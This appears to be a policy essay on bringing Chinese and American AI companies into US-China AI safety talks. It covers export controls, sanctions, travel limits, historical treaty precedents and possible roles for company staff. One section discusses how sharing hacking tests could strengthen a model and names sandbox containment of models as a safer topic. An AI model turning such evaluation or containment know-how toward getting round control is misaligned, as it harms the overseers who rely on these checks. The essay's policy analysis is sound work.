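Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than they appear, because officials can set an alert threshold without seeing training data or model designs. Companies have more reason to worry about revealing weaknesses. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that talks show Washington where China is succeeding and failing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese engineers who read this would have good reason to say less. Discussing weaknesses in models that are already public would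 be safer, since American evaluators can find those without help.

### Sanctions, accusations and travel

The US Commerce Department put Z.AI on its Entity List in January 2025, so American companies need a license to send it most technology that isn't already public. Alibaba sued the US Defense Department in June 2026, according to a trade newsletter from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. American lawyers may tell their clients to avoid such companies even where the law allows a conversation. The export rules don't cover published information, and they make an exception for some technology that companies share while writing standards. A written statement from the Commerce Department about what the dialogue permits would probably reassure lawyers more than either exception.

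Washington has also accused Chinese developers of copying American models. Fudan University describes a White House memorandum, issued before the May summit, that alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by actors based mainly in China. The accusations give American companies a strong reason not to explain how they detect suspicious accounts, because a company that had copied their models could use the explanation to avoid detection. But they give American companies little reason to refuse a warning from the same company about a dangerous altered copy of its model. The governments could discuss the accusations separately, as MacCarthy and Schonander want them to do with chip controls.

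Travel is another difficulty. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Meeting in Singapore or Geneva would solve only part of the problem, because engineers could reveal secrets there too. Companies might find it easier to get permission to send policy staff, who know fewer secrets, though these staff also know less about the tests.

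### China's draft export controls

China added another obstacle on October 16, 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Xinhua reports that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws. The restriction could cover the tools developers use to test their models' hacking ability.

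The draft would also restrict the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions: at least 10^26 calculations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Ernie 5.0 as above the parameter threshold. The controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, so an engineer could discuss the published version of Kimi K3. But giving American evaluators an unreleased successor to run on their own machines would probably require a license.

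The commerce ministry has left some room for exchanges. It promised automatic licenses for open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Its spokesperson also said that China wanted dialogue on loss of control and the spread of AI technology. The ministry's examples of automatic licensing do not include safety testing with a foreign government, but it could add this. Companies may be able to ask for the addition, since the ministry said, according to ifeng, that it had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft.

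Public consultation closed on November 15, and exporters have to register certain transfers until the final rules take effect, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company unsure whether its test tools were on the list would probably not take them abroad.

### When a safety lesson also teaches attack

A safety exchange can make a model more dangerous. For example, a developer could train its next model on the realistic tasks in a good set of hacking tests. Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability is sometimes hard to separate from building it. He would share with even an adversary a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety this precisely, so the two sides would have to judge each case.

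The United States shared technology for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, even with the Soviet Union, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Earlier contacts between the two countries helped, while a lack of contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. This supports holding AI talks before an emergency. The comparison is imperfect because tests of an AI model's hacking ability can help a developer improve that ability, whereas these locks don't make weapons more powerful.

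The two sides could reduce the danger by sharing what type of test they use, how they score it and how public models performed, while keeping the tasks secret. Methods for containing a model in a sandbox are a safer first topic than hacking or biology, because they mostly help people who want to keep control of the model.

### Lessons from chemical weapons and the ozone layer

Governments consulted chemical manufacturers while they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. The companies knew what a plant could reasonably declare and what an inspector could see without learning the plant's secrets. Many governments ran practice inspections at working plants before they finished the text, and the treaty lets a plant protect confidential information during an inspection. The AI talks could use similar practice runs. Both governments could send an invented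 case like Plover through the incident channel, with real developers taking part, and see where information failed to get through.

The comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention fails on verification. Inspectors can look for listed chemicals and the equipment that makes them in quantity, but a model's weights are easy to copy, and the copies may be anywhere. Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the convention, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, but AI companies have no such incentive yet.

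Industry experts also served on the technical panels of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The panels told governments which substitutes for the harmful chemicals worked and how quickly users could switch, so governments could tighten the limits as substitutes improved. A similar panel could advise negotiators on AI when a safeguard for open-weight models is reliable enough to expect from everyone.

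But the companies that made the harmful chemicals could sell the substitutes too, so stricter rules gave them a new market. The closest equivalent for a Chinese developer would be to sell access to a model instead of publishing it. Alibaba could do this fairly easily because it has a cloud business. A smaller company that attracts customers by giving its weights away would find it much harder, and would have more reason to tell the panel that no safeguard was ready.

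### How companies could take part

| Role | What the talks would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | Immediate answers from people who know the models | They would speak for the state and might lobby for their employer |
| Advisers to each delegation | Franker briefings in private | Officials may misunderstand the advice or leave it out |
| Members of a joint technical group | Direct comparison of tests; a place to return to unsolved problems | Sanctions, export rules and travel limits all apply |
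| Participants in standards bodies | Written methods that companies can use; easier treatment under both countries' export rules | Too slow for an emergency |

Appointing company staff as delegates seems the worst choice. An engineer who speaks for China can't easily admit that a Chinese model failed, and the other side would have to work out whether each answer came from the company or the ministry.

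MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts from government agencies. This would suit the United States better than China, which has no clear equivalent of CAISI. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution with both the ability to evaluate models and authority over national security and diplomacy. Company advisers could supply some of the missing technical knowledge if officials brought them to the host city and could consult them overnight.

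A joint technical group would be better for comparing tests and reviewing incidents. Godek and Elmgren propose something similar in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, based on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. A coordinating group of officials would oversee subgroups that include industry representatives. The subgroups would agree on definitions, exchange information, set up alert procedures and review past incidents. Officials would keep control of any commitments, and engineers could have time to work out why two tests gave different results.

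Standards bodies would be a good place to work on the alert form and the scoring rules for tests. Working there would also leave a public record of what the companies contributed, which the other roles might not.

The US government could ask for public comments on AI without waiting for Beijing. Kimmel wants it to do so, and points out that it asked for comments on a new US-China trade board after the May summit. One question he proposes is what early warning signs the latest open-weight models provide. Chinese developers know a good deal about this, and a public request would show whether any of them were willing and allowed to answer.

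Both governments would also have to choose which companies to invite. Alibaba and Huawei have the staff and the experience of working with officials, but a group with only these two would lack much of what DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI have learned from publishing their strongest models. Reserving at least one Chinese seat for a younger open-weight developer, and rotating it each year, would bring in that experience without making the group too large to work.
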